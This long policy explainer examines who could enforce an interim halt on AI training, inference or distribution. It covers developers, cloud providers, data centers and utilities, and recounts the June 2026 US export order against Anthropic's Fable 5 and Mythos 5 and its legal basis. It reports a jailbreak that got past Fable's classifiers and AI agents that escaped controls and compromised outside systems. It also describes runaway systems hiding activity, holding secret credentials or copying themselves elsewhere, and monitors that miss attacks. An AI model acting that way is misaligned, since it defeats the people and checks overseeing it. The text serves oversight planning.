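# Who could enforce an interim AI halt, and where enforcement fails

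## What an interim halt has to stop, and who is able to stop it

An interim halt is a temporary order to stop a specified AI activity while people investigate it, before anyone has reached a final finding. A government might issue one because a model has behaved alarmingly in testing, or because its safeguards have a gap of unknown size. Aviation regulators do much the same when they ground an aircraft type after a crash and then investigate. The main real case in AI is the US order of June 2026 that took two models offline at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

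An interim halt is short by design and easy to confuse with much larger proposals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a global halt in three stages: an emergency response to an acute danger, a pause of months to years, and a moratorium that could last decades. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants all three. An interim halt belongs to the emergency response, or at most to the opening weeks of the pause. Even for a halt this short, basic questions remain open. The paper's list of open research questions includes whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow, and under what legal powers.

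### Training, inference and distribution

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, describes a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, where each weight is the strength of a connection between units. Training is the computation that sets the weights. The model makes mistakes on examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce them. Anyone who has the finished weights, the program that runs them and a suitable machine has a working copy of the model.

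The file can be small enough to fit on a portable drive. Beam, a model that Reflection AI released in 2026, has about 501 billion weights. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they take up roughly 1,000 gigabytes at full precision and under 300 in the most compressed version.

An order to halt training stops a computation in progress. The first and longest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People in the field call these chips, and time on them, compute. Some developers own their chips and others rent them. A pause midway does limited damage, because hardware fails often in runs of this size and developers save their progress as they go. Reflection AI's engineers resized one training job repeatedly over about four weeks without losing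 its state. However, the saved file is itself a set of weights, and it remains after the run stops.

If the danger lies in a model already in use, a halt has to stop inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers or actions. An order against training would not do that. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) draws this conclusion, and also says authorities may need to separately restrict post-training, the later rounds of training that refine a model.

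Training and inference are hard to separate in practice. In reinforcement learning, now a major part of post-training, the model runs inference to attempt tasks, software grades the attempts, and the trainer uses the grades to adjust the weights. During Beam's reinforcement learning, Reflection AI had between 3.9 and 5.4 chips running the model for every chip updating it, so about four fifths of the chips in that training run were doing inference. An order that forbids "training" without defining it would invite a dispute over most of those chips.

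Distribution is the movement of weights to other people. With a hosted model, users send requests to servers that the developer or a cloud provider controls, and the weights stay on those servers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A halt on distribution therefore has most of its value before publication. Training and inference can be stopped and restarted, so halting them a day late allows roughly one more day of either.

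### The path of a request to a hosted model

When someone types a question into a chatbot on a phone, the model runs elsewhere, so switching off the phone doesn't stop it, as *Can we just pull the plug?*, a web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, explains. The question goes to the developer's software, which checks the account, may screen the text, and passes it to a router. Up to this point the developer is in control. It can close one account, remove one model from the list users can choose from, or unload the weights altogether. Sometimes another company sits between the user and the developer because it has built the model into its own product. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) stresses that the firm that trains a model is often not the firm that serves it to users.

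The router sends the question to a group of chips that each hold part of the model's weights in memory, because the whole model is too large for one chip. A popular model has many such groups in many places. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says, "There's no single plug to pull."

The servers often belong to a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power. The provider controls the customer's account, the machines and the network inside its facilities, and it can suspend any of them. One developer may use several providers. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that Anthropic has deliberately spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. A halt order directed at its providers would therefore have to name several companies, and each would have to carry it out. Forlini (2026),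 in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic also intends to set up its own data centers, which would put more of its computing under its direct control.

A data-center operator supplies the space, cooling and electrical connections for the servers, and may be a separate company from both the cloud provider and the developer. In a colocation center, tenants bring their own hardware and the operator keeps it running. The operator can shut off a room or a whole site. Network carriers connect the building to the rest of the internet. A utility supplies the electricity, but cutting the grid connection may not stop the machines if the site has backup power.

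Chip makers ordinarily have no control over a chip once they have sold it. That would change if chips could report their location or were built not to run without authorization. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, made a proposal of this kind in 2024, according to Axios. National authorities do not control the machines directly either, so they have to make someone else act. A bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, but the company itself would still do the disabling, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains.

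Control becomes less precise further down the path. The developer can withdraw one model and leave its other products running, but a cloud provider that suspends the developer's account takes those down too. An operator that closes a site may cut off unrelated tenants, and a utility may cut off more than the site.

### A copy on a private server

Suppose a small company downloads Beam and runs it on an eight-chip server in its own office. Employees' questions never leave the office, so there is no developer account to close, no developer router to reconfigure and no cloud provider involved. If Reflection AI announced a halt, the server would keep answering. The remaining points of control are the company that owns the server, the building and the electricity supply.

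Tse and colleagues observe that after an open release the developer also cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to a source. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. If the company running the model rents its server, a cloud provider is again involved, but the company is just one customer with eight chips among a great many others.

A developer can lose control of a model even when its weights are closed. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a closed model for private deployment, trains it further for cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation center. The license governs what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no means of stopping the modified system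 or the hardware it runs on. Whether a model is open or closed therefore doesn't fully determine who can stop it, and an authority planning a halt would first want to know where the copies are and who administers the machines they run on.

### A ladder of responses

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system in six steps, with the most precise and least costly first.

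| Step | Action | Actor | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from the network voluntarily; revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds passwords, tokens or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
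| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order could help but takes time |
| 5 | Compel network disconnection | Transit providers (network carriers), internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private parties must act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system reaches compute outside US jurisdiction |

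They see four ways to reach the bottom of the table. The developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to act, the system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer, or the people involved may not agree in time that they have lost control. They add that a capable adversarial system would try to bring about all four at once.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) sorts incidents by severity and reaches a similar order. For systems that resist control, he recommends monitoring and targeted isolation at the lowest level, and shutting down networks and denying compute in the middle. He reserves power shutdowns for the highest level, where he would accept catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse.

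Both schemes are for runaway systems, but most interim halts would probably involve a model that is working as intended and a developer that has a legal department and can be reached by phone. Colgan and colleagues exclude misuse and ordinary malfunction because someone can order the owners of those systems to act. In such cases, concealment and hidden passwords matter much less, and the halt depends mainly on the third and fourth steps. The ladder covers sites where models are in use, so it has no step for stopping a training run or keeping a file of weights from spreading. According to the paper that proposes the ladder, cutting power is also unlikely to work if a system can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order.

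### More places can run a model than could have made it

Running a model takes far less hardware than producing it, which makes copies outside the developer's control a bigger problem. Reflection AI pre-trained Beam on 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, then used about 10,500 for roughly four weeks of reinforcement learning. Running one copy with its full working memory takes eight chips of a closely related type, or four with either of the compressed versions. The four-chip setup is less than a thousandth the size of the one used for pre-training. The most compressed version keeps about 99 percent of the original's median benchmark score. In Reflection AI's tests, one copy on eight chips or fewer kept up with 64 coding sessions at once.

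Beam is smaller than some of its rivals, but larger models also need only a few servers. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) estimates that the smallest workable installations for four stand-ins for frontier models would need 8, 8, 16 and 32 Nvidia H200 chips. At eight chips per server, that is one to four servers.

A halt that reached only the large sites would still end most use, because serving millions of people takes many copies of a model. Tse and colleagues think that the compute and expertise needed to serve and modify the largest open-weight models keep the risk concentrated among well-resourced actors. Ansari notes that some ways of improving a finished model's results, such as sampling many answers or letting it reason at length, can use as much compute as a small training run. Someone with the model and only one server therefore can't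 do everything with it that a large company can.

A halt on running frontier models must reach more parties than a halt on training them. Few sites can train a frontier model, and they are hard to hide. Colgan and colleagues describe the sites that can run one as "more numerous, smaller and less visible". Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down a system that is confined to data centers. They doubt that anyone could shut down one that has spread widely across personal computers.

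### Four questions for every actor

The developer, cloud provider, data-center operator, utility, chip maker and state each control a different part of the chain, and the same questions apply to all of them.

Whether a party can halt a model depends on its technical control over the model, not its intentions. A developer can stop a model that it hosts, but it cannot shut down a copy on a server that someone else controls.

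Companies do not like to turn off a product that earns money, so a halt that depends on goodwill may fail just when the stakes are high. Forcing a company to halt requires a law that covers both the company and the activity, and an official with the authority to use it.

Withdrawing a hosted model is relatively fast because it is done largely through software. A court order against an unwilling building operator takes longer, and someone may move the weights in the meantime.

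Every stopping point leaves something running or stored beyond its reach, and a quick response can make this easy to miss. For example, a developer that takes down its hosted model within an hour has still not stopped the copies it licensed to run on other companies' machines.

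## The developer switches off its own model

A developer can stop a hosted model with the tools it already uses to run the service. The narrowest of these blocks a single request. Anthropic runs classifiers, small AI systems that check the traffic to and from the main model and block whatever looks dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, one of the two models in the June 2026 order, the company's software notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, a less powerful model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, can also stop a whole conversation, using an automated monitor that reviews the model's reasoning and actions, according to its documentation for programmers.

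The developer can also revoke an account. Some weeks before the June order, US officials asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company that had access to Mythos, its strongest model for hacking. Anthropic did so quickly, according to a source close to the company cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Companies that run AI agents can buy similar controls. According to Axios, Salesforce's MuleSoft sells one that halts a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, by blocking the credentials an agent needs.

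The developer can withdraw a model from all customers by making its service reject the model's name, which programs include in their requests. Those requests then return an error. The weights may still be in the chips' memory, and staff may still be able to use them. To stop inference entirely, engineers have to shut down the processes that hold the weights, which frees the chips to run something else.

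The developer can switch off its own model faster than any other party can, because it knows which machines run the model, its engineers have the passwords, and it makes much the same change whenever it retires an old version. If the alarm is false, the developer loses revenue and annoys customers, but the weights survive and the service can resume.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organizations in Project Glasswing, its defensive security program. It released Fable 5 to the general public, with classifiers to block dangerous requests. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*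 (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and Amazon notified Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

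On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 pm Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. The models stayed up past the 2:30 pm deadline. Many accounts of the episode mention this 90-minute deadline, which is easy to mistake for the time Anthropic had to obey the written order that came later.

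The order came at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as an "is informed" letter, which requires one named company to get an export license, effective immediately and without a public rulemaking. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. Members of Congress soon questioned the letter's legal basis in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

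The best record of the shutdown comes from Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. He could still use Fable at 9:01 pm Eastern, and he then ran a script that sent the model the word "hi" about once a minute and logged the result. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) shows that the 36th attempt got a reply just before 9:58 pm. The 37th failed at 9:59 pm with a "not found" error that recommended Opus 4.8 instead. That was 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, and almost nine hours after the phone call. One user's log can't show when everyone lost access, but Axios also puts the cutoff at about 10 pm.

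The engineering may have taken much less than 4 hours and 38 minutes, because that interval also includes the time Anthropic needed to read the letter, work out what it covered and decide how to comply.

### Why a ban on foreign users stopped everyone

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown. His letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a license before Anthropic could export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as sending it abroad, which is called a deemed export. The restriction therefore covered a French engineer working in San Francisco and Anthropic's own foreign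 staff, but not Americans at home.

Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so it suspended both models for all users. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy at the State Department and the White House, said in an interview in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that the company would have had to verify who its users were to keep serving even the domestic market. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people lost access to the model. That night, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's other models, including Opus 4.8, still worked.

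A developer's controls can block traffic by account or by model, but not by citizenship. If an order restricts access by citizenship, the quickest way for the developer to comply is to cut off more access than the order requires. Officials who want a narrow halt have to define its target using information the developer's systems already record.

The first relaxation did this on June 26, when Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions on an attached list, and for the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). A developer can match a list of organizations to accounts. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had also evaluated "diversion risks", an export-control term for goods ending up with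 someone other than the approved recipient.

Lutnick did not mention Fable 5 in his second letter, and the model stayed offline for everyone while the talks continued. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable came back on July 1 through Anthropic's own website, apps and programming interface. Access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms was to follow. Anthropic was still negotiating with officials over access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. Fable had been available to the public for less than four days before the shutdown, which lasted more than eighteen days.

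### What the government feared, and what Anthropic found

Officials gave more than one explanation for the controls. An administration official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos. The official wanted the model locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) recounts a different version from David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI. He said the government asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. The two explanations imply different end points for an interim halt. On Sacks's account, the halt could end once Anthropic repaired its classifiers, but on the official's account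 it would last until the government was ready, which Anthropic could not control.

Nolan also relays a report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The basis for that suspicion was unclear, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, testified about the order in Congress. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing office, does that kind of assessment. No interagency review took place, and Kessler said the rules did not require one.

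Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. On June 12 it described a technique that amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The model had found a few simple, known vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Fortune (2026) uses her words "Fix this code" to summarize the technique.

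Anthropic also said on June 12 that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws. In fuller tests over the next two weeks, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. Anthropic also disclosed that in one case Fable had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, a fact its first statement had left out. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

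Anthropic has the better case on what Amazon's researchers demonstrated. It named the models that matched Fable's results, while Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter. But officials had to decide on June 12, when they knew that someone had bypassed the safeguards on a very capable hacking model but not how much further the bypass went. Anthropic told them that day that other models could do the same, but its fuller tests came later. An interim halt is meant for that kind of uncertainty, although a government that uses one could at least tell the developer what it is worried about.

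Anthropic spent part of the shutdown training a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to the company, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. In June, governments had no agreed standard of this sort for deciding when a jailbreak justifies a halt.

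### Amazon's part

Amazon, the reported source of the warning, was also an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. It had invested about $13 billion since 2023, and Fortune (2026) reports that it committed to invest up to $20 billion more. In April Amazon valued its stake at roughly $74 billion on paper. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's chips, and according to Webull it has pledged to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon also sells access to Claude to its own cloud customers.

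Amazon therefore had a lot to lose from a shutdown. Fortune (2026) credits Anthropic with more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. That makes simple sabotage an unlikely motive, though some analysts were cynical about Amazon's motives. Herrera and Nolan add that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test Fable. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

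A large customer or supplier is well placed to notice a fault in a model because it has skilled staff and an interest in how the model behaves. It may also have commercial reasons to report the fault or to keep quiet. In June, Amazon told the Treasury about the finding in a phone call. The resulting order to Anthropic had no evidence attached, and the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. An authority that relies on such tips would need its own staff who could reproduce a finding within hours.

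### What the order left running

The order restricted who could receive the models. Its central sentence, as News Times quotes it, covers exports, re-exports and transfers but does not require deleting the weights or stopping training. Anthropic kept the weights throughout, so it could restore both models within a day after the order was lifted. Employees who were not foreign nationals could lawfully keep using both models and developing their successors.

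This limit made sense for a jailbreak, since the danger came from outside users. The order would have done little about a model that was dangerous inside the company, such as one that tried to break out of its test environment. A halt for that kind of danger has to cover internal inference and training. No government has ordered such a halt, but OpenAI has imposed several on itself.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

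In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In response, OpenAI paused inference on its research computers for any frontier model run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could safely restart. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and in mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned training run, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes an earlier internal halt, in which the company suspended staff access to a long-running model after failures that its tests had not anticipated, then restored limited access with new monitoring.

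OpenAI now has a standing procedure for such pauses. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a small unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

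Under OpenAI's rule, work stops unless the responders can prove in time that nothing is wrong. In most organizations, the burden of proof falls on the people who want to stop an expensive project.

The 30 minutes start only when the alert is issued, however. OpenAI aims to issue it within 30 minutes after its monitoring first flags the activity, so a pause could come an hour after the first sign. The procedure applies to reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol use tools. Since August 7, the monitoring has also covered all tool use by Astra, a stronger model. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference computing it covers. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown with no human involved.

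A rule like this depends on detection. Axios reports OpenAI's estimate that the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. In a less reassuring result, Anthropic's own monitor missed half of 40 specially designed simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. OpenAI can also change the rule because it is the company's own, and no outside authority can insist on the pause.

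### Why the June shutdown worked

Anthropic was willing to obey an order it thought was wrong. It had kept both models online that afternoon when the government demanded their removal by phone. Lutnick's letter required less, only a license for foreign access, but it carried penalties, and Anthropic complied within hours. Anthropic also had recently filed to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) observes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the sale. If a developer had stalled or refused, the government would have had to enforce the letter while the model kept running.

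The weights were also stored in few places. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The firms used it as a hosted service, so they had no copy of the weights to run when the service stopped.

Finally, Lutnick had to send the government's order only to Anthropic, an American company that US penalties can reach, even though three cloud companies also offered its models. Chinese developers are outside US jurisdiction, and McGuire told Schneider that regulation of this kind requires every company with models this capable to be within it.

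## US law that could compel a halt at once

Anthropic took both models offline within hours of the June letter, before any court could consider whether the letter was lawful. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the letter on export law, which Congress wrote mainly to keep American goods and know-how from strengthening foreign militaries. He used the closest law available, because Congress has not passed one for stopping an AI model while officials investigate it.

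The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" items, which are civilian items that also have military or similar uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, some of which allow "is informed" letters like the one Lutnick sent to Anthropic. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular customers, whereas Lutnick's covered every foreign national in the world.

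Commerce can issue the letters quickly because the U.S. Code (2021) exempts nearly all of its export-control work from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements. Under that act, federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and defend the result through ordinary judicial review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications but don't have to approve the letters, according to S&P Global.

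*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick cited. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations deals with foreign military intelligence, and section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies. The government can use either one only if the act covers the model and letting a person use the model counts as exporting it.

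### Is a model a controlled item?

The act covers commodities, software and technology, and its definition of technology includes information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Model weights fit this fairly well. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues for the government's authority in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) and calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls. The Biden administration put some weights on the control list in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. This matters less than it might seem, because section 744.22(b) applies to any item under the regulations, listed or not.

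However, Lutnick's letter named the models, not their weights. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and that the letter did not identify any item for which Fable or Mythos was "necessary". The government could reply that a control on a model covers its weights, since they are part of it. That is probably right, but it doesn't achieve much, because Anthropic's users never receive the weights. A control on the weights alone would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, including, Rozenshtein points out, some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

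### Is remote access an export?

Under the act, a company exports an item by sending it out of the United States in any manner, or by releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. A user in Toronto who types a question into Fable gets text back. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology" (Reddie, 2026).

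Commerce used to treat that sort of access as outside its control. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as not an export if the provider doesn't transfer the underlying technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions since. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June, according to Mayer Brown. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

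Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 BIS rule under which "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release of it. The essay considers the government's likeliest answer, which is distillation. A rival can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the replies, so in a sense each reply gives away a little of the technology. But export law has already dealt with a similar case, object code, which is the translated version of source code that computers run and people can hardly read. With a lot of effort, an engineer can sometimes work back from object code to source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. It is therefore hard to see why a laborious chance of copying a model should turn every conversation with it into a release.

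Rozenshtein has a better argument for the government. If Fable writes working attack code for someone abroad, that output may itself be "technology", because it is information necessary to develop or use hacking tools that the regulations already cover. Anthropic would have exported that output. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick targeted the models, not their outputs, and didn't name the controlled items those outputs would help someone build. Commerce could fix both faults by rewriting the letter.

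Even with a better letter, Commerce would have trouble justifying a complete ban. Most of Fable's answers have nothing to do with hacking, and a user who asks for help with a tax form receives nothing that Commerce controls. To cut off that user as a precaution, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Rozenshtein recognizes this, and Anthropic and the government disagreed on exactly that factual point. A judge would probably defer to officials on how dangerous the model was, but the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* requires judges to interpret statutes for themselves, including what "export" means.

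### Does a military-intelligence rule fit a ban on all foreigners?

Section 744.22 is much narrower than the order Lutnick built on it. The section, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and covers a few heavily restricted countries such as Iran and North Korea. BIS can require a license when it finds an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a military-intelligence use in one of those countries, or one of their military-intelligence agencies anywhere in the world. The rule defines such a use narrowly, as developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items in support of one of those agencies.

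The best argument for a halt that covers users with no military connection, such as a German hospital that uses Fable to summarize records, is the risk of diversion. Anthropic could not tell the hospital from a Russian military-intelligence officer using an account in Germany, so only a ban on everyone could keep the officer out. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities give the fear of foreign military use some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that fear to require a license for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The diversion argument is also very broad, since BIS could use it to halt any popular software that a spy might find useful.

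Anthropic had little chance of relief through a license, because BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. Lutnick's requirement applied "until further notice". He gave the first relief on June 26 by dropping the requirement for named institutions, not through a license. According to Axios, his second letter also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases for the two models. An order with no end date gives officials bargaining power as well as time to investigate.

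### "Interim controls" on what, exactly?

The other provision lets the Commerce Secretary impose interim controls, for example by sending a letter to a single company, but only on technology that has already been identified through a regular process. The U.S. Code limits the controls to "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", under which several departments identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The departments must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and how a control would affect American development, and they must give the public notice and a chance to comment.

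Fable and Mythos had been out for three days when the letter arrived, so Commerce could hardly have completed this process for them specifically, though it might have identified a broader class of AI models earlier. On June 18, in the letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process and, if not, what authority it had to skip it. If Commerce did skip it, the clause gave Lutnick no power over either model, and he could rely only on the military-intelligence rule.

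Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "facially plausible" but doubted that remote use was an export. Harvard Law Review calls the framework's backing "novel and uncertain". The two disagree less than those phrases suggest. The Harvard essay is the better guide to the actual order, because Rozenshtein published on June 15, a day before Bloomberg made the letter public, and had to guess which provisions Lutnick had used. Commerce could probably defend a control on the weights and on foreign staff who handle them directly, but its case for cutting off ordinary users was weak.

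### A lawsuit that ended before a ruling

One American legal-technology company, Legion LegalTech, had employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable. On June 23 it sued in the federal district court in Washington, asking a judge to vacate the order and signaling that it would seek an injunction, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The statutory argument was sensible, because the exemption from ordinary judicial review does not normally prevent a court from deciding whether an agency has acted entirely outside its statute.

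The court never ruled on the question, because the government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued and Legion dropped the case once it had access again. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Shutzer, Legion's lawyer, as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". A short halt is likely to end before a judge reaches the merits, so the next developer to receive such a letter will know little more about its legality than Anthropic did.

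The government can get companies to delay AI models even when its legal power to compel them is doubtful. President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary framework for reviewing new models and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. A second essay in Just Security argues that courts would immediately block a permit system with no plausible basis in statute. Ten days after the order, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited until July for approval to launch it broadly, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path. A company that expects a letter like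 Lutnick's may agree to wait without one, and a court would then have nothing to review.

### Why export law cannot stop a training run at home

The Export Control Reform Act gives the president power over exports, re-exports and "in-country transfers", which the act defines as changes of use or user within the same foreign country, so the term doesn't cover movements inside the United States. The president can also control what Americans do in connection with a short list of subjects, which includes nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence services, but not training AI models.

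Suppose an American company trains a model in Texas with American staff and gives nobody abroad access to it. The company has exported nothing, so an export license requirement would not apply, even if the model had started to deceive its developers.

An export letter could still disrupt the run. If foreign engineers work directly with the weights or source code, the company would need a license to keep sharing that material with them, and it might have to take them off the project immediately. It might also have to keep the finished weights out of data centers abroad. The letter could badly slow work at a laboratory with many foreign researchers and remove people who understand the danger, but the remaining staff could lawfully continue the run.

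### Emergency powers and injunctions

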